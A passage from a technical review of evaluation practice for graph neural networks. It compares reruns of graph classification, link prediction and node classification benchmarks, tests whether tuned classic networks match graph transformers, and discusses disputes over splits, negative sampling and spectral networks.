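3. Train the model once with every combination of settings in its grid, and keep the combination with the best validation accuracy.
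4. With that combination, train three new networks on the nine folds, holding out a random tenth of the data to decide when to stop. Average their accuracy on the test fold.
5. Repeat the whole process with each fold as the test fold, and average the ten results.

Each round splits NCI1, a dataset of 4,110 chemical compounds, into 411 graphs for testing, about 370 for validation and about 3,330 for training. A model with 72 combinations of settings needs 10 × (72 + 3) = 750 training runs per dataset, and the whole study took more than 47,000 runs. Each round may choose different settings, so the final score describes a model together with its search over settings, not a single trained network.

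Errica and colleagues added a graph-free baseline. For most of the chemical datasets it counts how many atoms of each type a molecule has and passes the counts to a small MLP. For the ENZYMES dataset and the social networks it applies one MLP to every node's features, sums the results and applies another. The table compares its mean accuracy with that of the best network, and the ± figures are standard deviations:

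| Dataset | Graph-free baseline | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| D&D | 78.4 ± 4.5 | 76.6 ± 4.3 (DGCNN) |
| PROTEINS | 75.8 ± 3.7 | 73.7 ± 3.5 (DiffPool) |
| ENZYMES | 65.2 ± 6.4 | 59.6 ± 4.5 (GIN) |
| NCI1 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 80.0 ± 1.4 (GIN) |
| IMDB-BINARY | 70.8 ± 5.0 | 71.2 ± 3.9 (GIN) |
| IMDB-MULTI | 49.1 ± 3.5 | 48.5 ± 3.3 (GIN) |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 82.2 ± 3.0 | 89.9 ± 1.9 (GIN) |
| REDDIT-5K | 52.2 ± 1.5 | 56.1 ± 1.7 (GIN) |
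| COLLAB | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 75.6 ± 2.3 (GIN) |

The baseline was ahead on D&D, PROTEINS, ENZYMES and IMDB-MULTI. (Errica and colleagues write that it was also best on IMDB-BINARY, but it was second there in their own results.) Apart from ENZYMES, these leads are about 2 points or less and well within the spread, so they are better treated as ties. On NCI1 the networks were clearly ahead, by as much as 10 points.

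Nodes in the five social datasets have no features, so these results use each node's number of neighbours as its feature. This gave the baseline a little information about the edges. Without this feature, the baseline scored 50.7% on IMDB-BINARY, no better than guessing, while GraphSAGE scored 69.9%. Adding the feature raised DGCNN from 77.1% to 87.8% on REDDIT-BINARY. It also changed the order of the networks, with GIN leading the others on three of the five social datasets without it and on all five with it. So GIN still did well in the fair test, although its original paper had reported the wrong kind of score.

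The rerun test accuracies differed from the published ones in most cases. Average validation accuracy was always at least as high as test accuracy, as usually happens when models are chosen by their validation scores.

Other researchers have since used this study's fixed folds, but older evaluation practices persist. *Invariant-Based Weight Sharing for Message Passing* (2026) gives results under both this study's protocol and the GIN paper's, because results are otherwise hard to compare across papers. *OpenGLT* (2025), a benchmark for graph-level tasks, reports that splits, tuning protocols and metrics still vary.

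### Link prediction and its negative examples

Researchers test link prediction on true edges hidden from the model and on pairs of nodes with no edge, called negatives. The model scores each of these pairs, and three metrics are common. AUC is the probability that a random true edge scores higher than a random negative. Hits@K is the share of true edges that rank in the top K against the negatives. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by each true edge's rank.

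*Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023) reran 19 methods on seven datasets and found that earlier papers had used different splits, metrics and test-time information for the same data. Neo-GNN had a published score of 57.5 on ogbl-collab, a graph of collaborations between authors, but its inventors had left out the validation edges that the other methods used during testing. With those edges it scored 66.1 and came first. On ogbl-citation2, a citation graph, earlier papers had treated links as one-way for simple formulas but two-way for neural networks. When Li and colleagues treated them as two-way for both, the formulas' MRR rose from about 50 to about 75.

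The random negatives were a separate problem. Almost all of them are pairs with no common neighbours, so counting common neighbours is enough to reject them. They also poorly match the usual use of link prediction. A service that suggests friends has to rank a user's possible friends against one another, and it gains little from knowing that two strangers are an unlikely pair.

Li and colleagues proposed a harder test, HeaRT. For a true edge between u and a, every negative keeps either u or a and replaces the other node. HeaRT selects plausible negatives using three measures: the number of common neighbours, giving more weight to those with few links; personalised PageRank, which estimates how easily a random walk from one node reaches the other; and the similarity of the nodes' features. Each true edge gets 500 negatives, 250 that keep u and 250 that keep a.

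Scores fell sharply. On Cora, GCN's MRR dropped from 32.5 to 16.6, and on ogbl-citation2 the best score dropped from almost 90 to 23. The ranking of methods also changed. Li and colleagues count formulas, node embeddings and ordinary GNNs as simple methods, and GNNs that add information about each pair of nodes as advanced ones. Simple methods took 5 of the 21 top-three places with random negatives and 10 with the harder ones, and their first places rose from one to three.

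Some of this shift may come from the change of metric, because on three of the datasets Li and colleagues ranked models by Hits@K in the old test and by MRR in the new one. On ogbl-ddi, a graph of drug interactions, matrix factorisation (which learns a vector for each node without message passing) ranked first under HeaRT by MRR but sixth by Hits@20. *Rethinking Link Prediction for Directed Graphs* (2025) also reports that results depend on the metric. AUC barely separates the methods, and some with a high Hits@100 do relatively poorly on accuracy.

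HeaRT also made results more stable. On Cora, the average standard deviation over seeds fell from 5.2 points to 0.8. Lower scores explain only part of that drop, since GCN's standard deviation fell from 21% of its score to 2%. Developers of new methods now use HeaRT, and *TGSBM* (2026), for example, includes HeaRT results for a new link predictor on five datasets.

*Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses another flaw of random negatives. A node with 100 edges is 100 times as likely as a node with one edge to appear in a random true edge, but both are equally likely to appear in a random negative. A method can therefore score well just by multiplying the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours).

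Suppose the logarithm of the degree follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the degrees at the two ends of an edge are independent. Among the ends of true edges, the mean of the logarithm is then μ + σ², with the same σ. The logarithm of the degree product therefore has mean 2μ + 2σ² for true edges and 2μ for negatives, and variance 2σ² for both. The difference between a random true edge and a random negative has mean 2σ² and standard deviation 2σ, which gives

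$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma}\right) = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 1 the AUC is 0.84, even though the method knows nothing about who is connected to whom.

Aiyappa and colleagues tested 26 link prediction methods on 90 graphs. The degree product, which scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their degrees, had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th. The researchers then sampled the negative pairs with the same bias towards high-degree nodes as the real edges. The degree product's AUC fell to 0.54, and it ranked last, while GCN rose from 14th to 2nd and GIN fell from 9th to 20th. The new ranking was also closer to the methods' ranking at recommending neighbours for each node.

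Rerunning models under one protocol can undo a reported gain. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) retested a published method that multiplies simple similarity scores by PageRank. On eight networks with a uniform protocol, the improvement did not hold up for six of the seven scores. The paper's own variant, which uses a different measure of node importance, improved on the plain scores, but those gains became losses with degree-matched negatives.

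### Choosing settings on the test edges

Many link prediction papers have only a training and a test set, and their authors choose the settings that score best on the test edges. Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Data Splitting Strategies on Parameterized Link Prediction Algorithms*, measured the effect for 11 algorithms on 60 networks. For each they found AUC\*, the test score when the test edges choose the setting, and AUC′, the score on the same test edges when separate validation edges choose it. The loss ratio is

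$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{|\text{AUC}^* - \text{AUC}'|}{\text{AUC}^*}$$

If the scores were 0.90 and 0.87, for example, the difference would be 3.3% of the higher score. The average was 3.6%. It was 0.5% for a formula that counts short paths, 5.7% for a GCN-based model, and 7.7% for a method that spreads similarity scores through the network. Choosing settings on the test set therefore favours methods that are more sensitive to them.

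The ranking changed too. When the test set held 10% to 25% of the edges, DeepWalk, which learns node vectors from random walks, ranked first if settings were tuned on the test edges. The GCN-based model overtook it if they were tuned on validation edges. With larger test sets, the same switch moved DeepWalk from the top two or three to the bottom three.

The loss ratio may measure more than leakage. Jiao and colleagues attribute the high values for neural models partly to the smaller training set left after some edges go to validation. Tao Zhou, a coauthor, had defended the two-set split more than a decade earlier, and a colleague who disagreed withdrew his name from their joint paper. Zhou writes in the acknowledgements of the Jiao paper that the colleague was right.

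### What a shared search space leaves open

Rerunning the same models under one protocol and then changing the split, input features or negative examples can show that a ranking depends on the procedure, but not that the shared search space suited every model. Shchur and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy on Cora and Citeseer and reused them on the other six datasets. The vector length, learning rate and dropout rate they chose for GCN were the highest in the grid, so higher values may work better. GAT's failures on Amazon Photo may also come from using settings chosen on Cora and Citeseer.

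On ENZYMES, Errica and colleagues tried 72 hyperparameter combinations for the baseline, including three learning rates, and 32 for GIN, all with a learning rate of 0.01. In the normal model of tuning, the baseline's extra trials raise its expected best score by only about 0.3 standard deviations, but more trials at 0.01 could not have shown whether GIN does better at another learning rate.

Li and colleagues faced the tightest limits. Their grid had 324 combinations for the three small datasets but generally only six for the large ones, with three layers and vectors of length 256. They also trained every method with one negative per true edge. The method BUDDY had a published score of 78.5 on ogbl-ddi with six negatives per true edge but scored 29.6 under the shared rule, apparently because it needed the extra negatives.

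Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, showed how much the limits could hide. They improved a graph autoencoder, which uses a GCN to compute a vector for each node and scores a pair from its two vectors. Their search included vectors of up to length 1,024. They also removed the ReLU steps between layers, added residual connections and, on some datasets, gave each node a trainable starting vector. They then applied the same treatment to NCN, an advanced method that uses common neighbours. The scores are Hits@100 on ogbl-ppa, a graph of protein associations, and Hits@20 on ogbl-ddi:

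| Source of the score | GCN, ogbl-ppa | NCN, ogbl-ppa | GCN, ogbl-ddi | NCN, ogbl-ddi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published earlier | 18.7 | 61.2 | 37.1 | 82.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 29.6 | 62.6 | 49.9 | 76.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | 78.4 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 92.8 |

Li and colleagues' rerun raised GCN's scores on both datasets but left it far behind NCN, and the later work put GCN ahead. Some of the gain came from changing the model to use trainable starting vectors rather than from tuning. On ogbl-ppa, the improved model scored 78.4 with these vectors but only 21.4 with the original node features.

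In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, which takes its baseline scores from earlier papers, their autoencoder beats NCN on six of seven datasets. When NCN gets the same improvements as the autoencoder, it leads on five of the seven by 0.4 to 1.7 points, while the autoencoder still leads on ogbl-ppa and ogbl-ddi. All of these results use the older, easier negatives, so the ranking could change again under HeaRT.

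## Retuned classic networks on node classification

Ma and colleagues got an old link predictor to outperform its successors, partly by searching more settings than earlier studies had. Luo and colleagues did much the same for node classification in 2024. They retuned GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on 18 datasets and compared them with graph transformers, which earlier papers had reported as clearly better.

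### The search and the scores

Eight of the datasets are homophilous, including Cora and the co-author and Amazon graphs of Shchur and colleagues. Six are heterophilous. One of these, Roman-Empire, has 18 classes and a node for every word of a Wikipedia article. Its edges connect words that are adjacent or linked by a grammatical dependency. The other four datasets are large, from 132,534 nodes (ogbn-proteins) to 2.4 million (ogbn-products).

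Luo and colleagues took their search space from Polynormer, one of the rival transformers. For heterophilous graphs they added networks of 12, 15 and 20 layers, which raised the full grid from 2,160 combinations to 2,808. They report choosing settings by validation score and averaging five runs.

They also retrained the transformers, with the same ranges for shared hyperparameters and the original papers' ranges for the rest. Some improved a great deal. SGFormer's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 82.4% on pokec, a social network with 1.6 million users, and NodeFormer's rose from 64.5% to 74.8% on Roman-Empire. The published scores of some newer models were therefore too low as well. Polynormer never gained more than 1.1 points, probably because its developers had already searched the same hyperparameter space.

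The classic networks gained more. These are four of the largest or best-known changes, in per cent accuracy except for ogbn-proteins, where the score is the AUC times 100:

| Network and dataset | Earlier published score | After retuning | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 81.6 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| GCN, Roman-Empire | 73.7 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| GCN, pokec | 75.5 | 86.3 | 86.1 |
| GAT, ogbn-proteins | 72.0 | 85.0 | 79.9 |

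One of the three classic networks came first on 17 of the 18 datasets. The exception was Roman-Empire, where Polynormer led GCN by 1.4 points. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier papers may have overstated the advantage of transformers by comparing them with poorly configured baselines.

Even the exception on Roman-Empire depends on the search space. The search space in the first version of the paper, from June 2024, included jumping knowledge, which adds up the outputs of all layers to form a node's final vector. The researchers had tried only subsets of settings chosen from experience. GraphSAGE reached 92.2%, half a point behind Polynormer and within the spread of both models. For the October revision they searched more thoroughly, found that jumping knowledge made little difference on most datasets, and dropped it. GraphSAGE's score fell to 91.1%.

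The final search also went beyond the stated learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The chosen settings use 0.0005 for ogbn-arxiv and pokec, and 0.003 for ogbn-products. If the transformers did not get these extra values, they had a smaller search budget on three of the four large graphs.

### Where the gains came from

To find out which settings mattered, Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time from each tuned network. For GCN the results were:

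| GCN | Roman-Empire | Minesweeper | pokec | ogbn-arxiv | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 91.3 | 97.9 | 86.3 | 73.5 | 85.1 |
| Without normalization | 90.5 | 96.9 | 85.2 | 71.5 | not used |
| Without dropout | 85.1 | 94.3 | 84.5 | 72.1 | 83.5 |
| Without residual connections | 74.8 | 86.5 | 79.6 | 72.9 | not used |

Without residual connections, the tuned GCN scores 74.8% on Roman-Empire, about one point above its old published score. By this measure, residual connections account for 16.4 of the 17.6 points gained. That is probably an overestimate, because the test removes them without retuning the other settings. The tuned network has nine layers, and a GCN without residual connections might do better with fewer.

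There is a plausible reason for so large an effect. Only about 5% of the edges in Roman-Empire join words of the same class. Take a word with three neighbours that each have three neighbours themselves. In a GCN layer its own vector gets a weight of 1/4 and its neighbours get the other 3/4, and the same matrix then multiplies the whole sum. The network cannot treat the word's own features differently from those around it. The residual version adds a separate term:

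$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(l-1)} W_r^{(l)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, h_u^{(l-1)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

(Normalization and dropout are left out here.) The matrix $W_r$ acts only on the node's own vector. GraphSAGE has such a matrix by design, and its best settings on Roman-Empire include no residual connections. In *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning*, Gaur and Sharma (2026) trained two-layer GraphSAGE, GAT and GCN networks without normalization or residual connections. On Roman-Empire, GraphSAGE scored 83.7%, while GAT and GCN, which have no such matrix, scored 59.5% and 59.3%.

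Depth helped mainly on heterophilous graphs. The best networks on homophilous graphs had two to six layers, but on Minesweeper, a synthetic 100 × 100 grid, GCN used 12 layers and the other two networks used 15. Extra depth did little harm. On Roman-Empire, a 20-layer GCN scored 90.4%, less than a point below the nine-layer one, so over-smoothing was not a serious obstacle with residual connections and normalization.

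Normalization mattered most on large graphs. On ogbn-proteins, removing it lowered GraphSAGE's score by 4.8 points and GAT's by 4.7. No single component explains GAT's rise from 72.0 to 85.0 on that dataset. The losses from removing normalization, dropout and residual connections separately add up to 9.8 points, and the remaining 3.2 may come from depth, width or neighbour sampling during training. GCN reached only 77.3, below five of the seven transformers. GAT's 7.7-point lead over GCN, with each model tuned separately, is good evidence that architecture can matter.

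### How clear the 17 wins are

The top-ranked model can lead by a very small margin. For each dataset, the next table gives the best classic network and the best transformer, using the higher of the transformer's published and retrained scores. The ± figures are standard deviations over runs.

| Dataset | Best classic network | Best transformer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN 85.10 ± 0.67 | SGFormer 84.82 ± 0.85 | 0.28 |
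| CiteSeer | GCN 73.14 ± 0.67 | GraphGPS 72.73 ± 1.23 | 0.41 |
| PubMed | GCN 81.12 ± 0.52 | SGFormer 80.60 ± 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Computer | GAT 94.09 ± 0.37 | Polynormer 93.78 ± 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Photo | GraphSAGE 96.78 ± 0.23 | Polynormer 96.57 ± 0.23 | 0.21 |
| CS | GraphSAGE 96.38 ± 0.11 | Exphormer 95.92 ± 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Physics | GCN 97.46 ± 0.10 | NAGphormer 97.35 ± 0.12 | 0.11 |
| WikiCS | GAT 81.07 ± 0.54 | Polynormer 80.26 ± 0.92 | 0.81 |
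| Squirrel | GCN 45.01 ± 1.63 | SGFormer 42.65 ± 2.41 | 2.36 |
| Chameleon | GCN 46.29 ± 3.40 | SGFormer 45.21 ± 3.72 | 1.08 |
| Amazon-Ratings | GAT 55.54 ± 0.51 | Polynormer 54.96 ± 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN 91.27 ± 0.20 | Polynormer 92.66 ± 0.60 | −1.39 |
| Minesweeper | GCN 97.86 ± 0.24 | Polynormer 97.49 ± 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Questions | GCN 79.02 ± 0.60 | Polynormer 78.94 ± 0.78 | 0.08 |
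| ogbn-proteins | GAT 85.01 ± 0.46 | SGFormer 79.92 ± 0.48 | 5.09 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GCN 73.53 ± 0.12 | Polynormer 73.46 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ogbn-products | GraphSAGE 83.89 ± 0.36 | Polynormer 83.82 ± 0.11 | 0.07 |
| pokec | GCN 86.33 ± 0.17 | Polynormer 86.10 ± 0.05 | 0.23 |

Tuned classic networks lead transformers by more than either model's standard deviation on only four datasets: CS, Amazon-Ratings, ogbn-proteins and pokec. This is a lenient criterion, because with five runs per model a lead must be about 1.5 standard deviations to pass the usual 5% test. By the same criterion, the classic networks clearly lose on Roman-Empire. The results are four wins, one loss and 13 near-ties, so it is much more accurate to say that tuned classic networks match transformers than that they beat them.

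However, the classic networks come out slightly ahead in all 13 near-ties. If each were a fair coin toss, this would happen about once in 8,000 times. Either the classic networks have a small real advantage on these datasets, or something in the procedure favoured them.

Taking the best of three classic networks may partly explain their lead, but it probably isn't the main reason. The transformer column also reports the best of several models, seven on most datasets and four on the heterophilous ones, so luck in picking the highest score should help the transformers more. Among the classic networks, GCN takes first place on ten datasets, GAT on four and GraphSAGE on three. GCN alone beats every transformer on 13 datasets, while GAT does so on eight and GraphSAGE on seven. The evidence supports the claim that some message-passing network is usually good enough, but a researcher with a new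 dataset would have to tune all three and choose between them on validation data, whereas the 17 winners in the table are the networks with the highest test scores.

The comparison with networks designed for heterophily is weaker. Luo and colleagues report that the classic networks surpass five such models, but of the competing models they retuned only the transformers, and they took the scores of these five from earlier work. GPRGNN, for example, is listed at 64.9% on Roman-Empire, and its score after the same tuning is unknown.

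The total also depends on which 18 datasets are in the collection. *When Design Rules Break* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of datasets can matter. Sharma and Sharma trained seven message-passing networks on 24 datasets with identical, untuned settings, and asked when GIN does better by summing the vectors of a node's neighbours than by averaging them. Label informativeness, which measures how much a neighbour's class reveals about a node's own class, predicted the answer well on 16 commonly used datasets (a rank correlation of 0.89). Over all 24, the correlation fell to 0.51. The difference came from Facebook friendship networks. On four of them, summing did better by 7 to 10% although label informativeness was almost zero. Luo and colleagues' collection contains none of these networks.

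### The dispute over Cora

The gain on Cora needs a separate explanation because the tuned GCN there uses neither normalization nor residual connections. It is the 2016 network with three layers and longer vectors, and it scores 3.5 points higher.

Chen, Yang and Jiang (2025), in *Wide & Deep Learning for Node Classification*, object to how Luo and colleagues obtained this score. They write that the released code records the test accuracy after every pass through the training data and reports the highest value, and that it divides the datasets anew at random. They then trained GCN and GAT with the published best settings on the standard fixed split, and stopped training by a rule taken from an earlier paper:

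| Network | Source | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Luo and colleagues | 85.1 | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GCN | Chen and colleagues | 81.9 | 71.8 | 79.5 |
| GAT | Luo and colleagues | 84.5 | 72.2 | 80.3 |
| GAT | Chen and colleagues | 80.8 | 69.3 | 78.4 |

The GCN figure of 81.9% on Cora matches what Shchur and colleagues measured on that split in 2018. GAT did worse than the 83.0% reported in its original paper.

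The complaint about the split is correct. Gaur and Sharma reran the original code and describe the split of all three citation networks as a random draw per class with the seed 123. Luo and colleagues write that they follow Kipf and Welling's setting, but they apparently use only the same number of training papers per class, not the same papers. The gain from 81.6% to 85.1% therefore reflects both better settings and a different test set, and most of it may come from the test set. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new split was a way to get "lucky" scores. That is hard to establish, and programmers often use 123 as a default.

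The evidence on test accuracy is less clear. Luo and colleagues state in their appendix that they report the test accuracy of the model with the highest validation score. This is the correct procedure, but it contradicts Chen and colleagues' reading of the code. Gaur and Sharma reran 33 tuned configurations and report that all came within one standard deviation of the published numbers. By the standard deviations in the final 2024 tables, eight of the 33 fall slightly outside that range, though none is off by more than 0.9 points. The rerun shows that the scores are reproducible but not how the code picks them, since a rerun with the same code would repeat any flaw in it.

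Chen and colleagues' rerun also has problems. It changed the split and the stopping rule at the same time, and it used settings that Luo and colleagues had chosen for other data. A new search on the standard split might well find better settings. Chen and colleagues were also proposing a new network, GCNIII, which looks better when its baselines score lower.

Tuning on Cora can overuse the validation labels, which cover 500 papers, while only 140 have training labels. In *Rethinking the Setting of Semi-supervised Learning on Graphs* (2022), a GCN reached 85.8% by exploiting the validation labels through tuning. A long search can unintentionally do the same to some extent.

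The random split affects only three datasets, and the leads over the transformers there were already within the spread. If Luo and colleagues retrained the transformers on the same split, those comparisons are still like for like. Roman-Empire comes with predefined splits, and choosing the best test epoch could hardly produce a gain of 17 points there. But it could produce leads of a few tenths of a point over transformer scores taken from other papers, and most of the 13 near-ties are of that size.

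### Whether a nine-layer GCN is a simple baseline

Gaur and Sharma raise a different objection. Luo and colleagues wrote of "slight hyperparameter tuning", but the networks that they tuned for Minesweeper and Roman-Empire have 9 to 15 layers with normalization and mostly with residual connections. Gaur and Sharma call them deep residual networks, which are not GCNs in Kipf and Welling's sense. Their plain two-layer GCN shows how far apart the two are:

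| Dataset | Plain two-layer GCN | Earlier published GCN | Tuned GCN | Polynormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 74.1 | 89.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 51.7 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Roman-Empire | 59.3 | 73.7 | 91.3 | 92.7 |

Luo and colleagues had already answered this by treating the additions as hyperparameters. They describe normalization, dropout, residual connections and depth as standard in all kinds of neural networks, and note that Kipf and Welling's own paper used residual connections. Their follow-up, *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025), again calls such parts established techniques. Other researchers have not settled on a name for the tuned networks. *Unifying and Enhancing Graph Transformers via a Hierarchical Mask Framework* (2025) classes them separately from the plain ones, as "Enhanced Classic GNNs". *When Do LLMs Help With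 Node Classification?* (2025), which uses them as baselines for language models, attributes their strength largely to an expanded design space.

The right baseline depends on the claim. If a paper claims that attention between distant nodes improves accuracy, its baseline should have every other part of the transformer, including normalization and residual connections. The tuned GCN is a much better control for this claim than the plain one, and the small gaps in the table of 18 datasets suggest that attention added little. If the claim is that the field made no progress after 2016, the tuned GCN is evidence against it, because its best version uses residual connections on 11 of the 18 datasets and omits both residual connections and normalization only on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Chameleon. Besides helping training, a residual connection with its own trained matrix lets GCN treat a node's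 own vector separately, which is the feature that distinguishes GraphSAGE.

Some graphs need even less than a plain GCN. Gaur and Sharma's own method for homophilous graphs trains nothing by gradient descent. It spreads the features $X$ along the edges $K$ times with GCN's weights, collected in a matrix $\tilde{A}$, and then finds the class weights in one step by ridge regression:

$$H = \tilde{A}^K X, \qquad W = \arg\min_{M}\; \big(\lVert H_S M - Y_S \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M \rVert^2\big)$$

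The subscript $S$ marks the rows for training nodes, $Y_S$ holds their classes, and $\alpha$ limits the size of the weights. This minimum has an exact formula. With an optional smoothing step and richer features on two datasets, the method came within 1.5 points of all three tuned networks on all seven homophilous datasets in the study. This leaves little room for real differences in a ranking of deep networks on those graphs. On Minesweeper and Roman-Empire, Gaur and Sharma used a more elaborate method of the same kind, which fell 7 to 8 points short of the tuned networks.

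Gaur and Sharma also claim that their method beats the best plain two-layer network on six homophilous datasets, but the comparison is unsound. They took the plain networks' scores from Shchur and colleagues, who trained on 20 nodes per class, or 160 nodes for the Amazon Photo graph. Gaur and Sharma trained their own method on splits from Luo and colleagues, which use 60% of that graph for training, about 4,600 nodes. Much of the apparent 4.9-point lead on Photo probably comes from the additional labels.

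### Newer transformers and older scores

Papers proposing new transformers since 2024 treat the tuned networks in very different ways. In *GraphTARIF* (2025), a new linear transformer (one whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of nodes) outranks the tuned GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. The tuned networks have average ranks between 3.0 and 4.0 on the paper's five homophilous datasets, and the new model ranks first on the heterophilous ones wherever a score is available. These are stronger baselines than most earlier transformers were compared with. However, the tuned scores on the homophilous datasets are copied from Luo and colleagues' tables, which they match to the second decimal, so the older networks keep their 2024 tuning.

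Other comparisons omit the tuned networks. *Neighbourhood Transformer* (2026) reports that its new model beats the best existing message-passing networks on eight of ten graphs, but it takes its baseline scores from earlier papers and leaderboards. It lists GCN at 73.7% on Roman-Empire, almost 18 points below the score Luo and colleagues published two years earlier. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (2026) makes a more careful comparison by rerunning the tuned baselines.

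A benchmark can reach the opposite conclusion to Luo and colleagues' through its choice of baseline. *OpenGT* (2025) finds that most graph transformers clearly outperform the classic networks on heterophilous graphs and are comparable with them on homophilous ones, but it uses plain versions of the classic networks and leaves out those designed for heterophily. Its results are compatible with the ablations, in which residual connections matter most on heterophilous graphs. The gap between a transformer and a plain GCN is real, but these results give no reason to attribute it to attention.

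### Spectral networks

Spectral networks are another family that its inventors justified by theory. They treat the features of the nodes as a signal and reshape its frequencies, as an equalizer does with sound. The frequencies come from the Laplacian matrix $L = I - \hat{A}$, where $\hat{A}$ holds normalized edge weights like GCN's. Computing them exactly is expensive, so these networks usually replace the reshaping with a polynomial in $L$. With two steps the polynomial is

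$$a_0 X + a_1 L X + a_2 L^2 X = (a_0 + a_1 + a_2)\,X - (a_1 + 2a_2)\,\hat{A}X + a_2\,\hat{A}^2 X$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the features of each node, its neighbours and the nodes two steps away, so it is message passing.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Spectral GNNs Are Neither Spectral Nor Superior for Node Classification*, use this equivalence to argue against spectral GNNs as a whole. They argue that the frequencies have no proper meaning, because Fourier analysis relies on shifting a signal along a line or grid, and a general graph has no such shift. They add that on a graph of $n$ nodes a polynomial of degree $n - 1$ reproduces any filter exactly if the eigenvalues of $L$ are distinct, which they think undermines the usual account of short polynomials as approximations. This second argument seems weaker, because on Cora the exact polynomial would have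 degree 2,707, and its existence does not stop a degree-two polynomial from approximating a smooth filter well.

Jiang and colleagues' evidence on performance comes from two networks for directed graphs. One is MagNet, which encodes edge direction in complex numbers. They show algebraically that a MagNet layer amounts to a GraphSAGE layer with GCN's normalization, plus a term for the difference between incoming and outgoing neighbours. MagNet mostly performs like GraphSAGE, except on the Telegram dataset, where an MLP given only each node's counts of incoming and outgoing edges scored 89.4%. GraphSAGE's averaging tends to erase these counts, because the average of identical vectors is the same for two neighbours as for two hundred. GCN's normalization keeps some trace of them.

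Jiang and colleagues attribute MagNet's equivalence to a coding error, an extra subtraction of the identity matrix $I$, and expect that a corrected version would do worse. This is doubtful. The eigenvalues of $L$ lie between 0 and 2, and subtracting $I$ is the usual way to shift them to the range from −1 to 1, where the Chebyshev polynomials that MagNet uses are normally defined. The subtraction also does not change what a layer with two terms and freely trained matrices can compute, because $XW_1 + LXW_2$ equals $X(W_1 + W_2) - \hat{A}XW_2$, which has the same form as the supposedly faulty version.

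One of HoloNet's modules is meant to combine information from nodes several steps away, but Jiang and colleagues found that the released code repeats the first step with different coefficients. Only the results on Chameleon and Squirrel depend on this module, and both datasets also have faults. When Jiang and colleagues varied such coefficients in a simpler message-passing network that also rescaled its vectors, accuracy stayed between 78.9% and 79.9%.

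They call on researchers to stop developing spectral networks for node classification. Two models for directed graphs are narrow evidence for that, since the paper does not retune spectral and ordinary networks equally across many datasets. Luo and colleagues' tables do not provide that comparison either. GPRGNN learns a weight for every number of steps, which gives it the polynomial form above, and the tuned GCN beats it on all six heterophilous graphs, by 26 points on Roman-Empire. But GPRGNN is one of the five models that Luo's team did not retune.

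## Retuned classic networks on molecules and long-range tasks

Attention should help most when a prediction depends on nodes that are far apart in the graph. In 2022 researchers assembled five datasets to test this, and these became the usual way to show that a new architecture can handle long distances. Transformers led at first, but after later hyperparameter searches, classic networks overtook them on two of the datasets and narrowed the gap on others.

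### Five datasets meant to need distant nodes

Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues (2022) argued in *Long Range Graph Benchmark* that models can do well on popular molecular datasets using mostly local information. A typical graph in these datasets has about 25 atoms, and the target in one of them, ZINC, amounts to counting small substructures. They looked for datasets with larger graphs, tasks that should depend on distant nodes, and a benefit from knowing the overall shape of the graph.

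| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Average distance between two nodes, in steps | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func | 15,535 | 151 | 20.9 | Which of ten functions a peptide has |
| Peptides-struct | 15,535 | 151 | 20.9 | Properties of its 3D shape, such as length |
| PascalVOC-SP | 11,355 | 479 | 10.7 | Type of object in each region of an image |
| COCO-SP | 123,286 | 477 | 10.7 | The same, with 81 classes instead of 21 |
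| PCQM-Contact | 529,434 | 30 | 4.6 | Which distant atoms of a molecule touch |

Each graph in the peptide datasets is one peptide, a short chain of amino acids. In the two image datasets, each node is a superpixel (a small patch of similar pixels), and an edge joins superpixels that share a boundary. In PCQM-Contact, a model has to find pairs of atoms that are more than five bonds apart but within 3.5 ångströms of each other in space.

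Dwivedi and colleagues compared four message-passing networks with two transformers, all limited to about 500,000 trained weights. A transformer scored best on four of the five datasets. On Peptides-func, the best transformer had an average precision of 0.644, against 0.607 for GatedGCN. On Peptides-struct, the best transformer had an average error of 0.253, against 0.336 for GatedGCN. On COCO-SP, GatedGCN performed about as well as the transformers, one of which did not finish training within 60 hours.

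GPS (also called GraphGPS) later extended the lead. Each of its layers combines a message-passing layer, often GatedGCN, with attention between all nodes, and then applies a small MLP to each node. Many later papers on transformers used the same code and copied its message-passing scores.

In the original results, GCN's error on the Peptides-struct training graphs was 0.294, higher than the best transformer's error on unseen graphs. GCN could not fit even its training data, which suggests that something was wrong with the baselines. A lack of distant information might explain the poor fit, but so might a badly configured network.

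### A new search under the same limit

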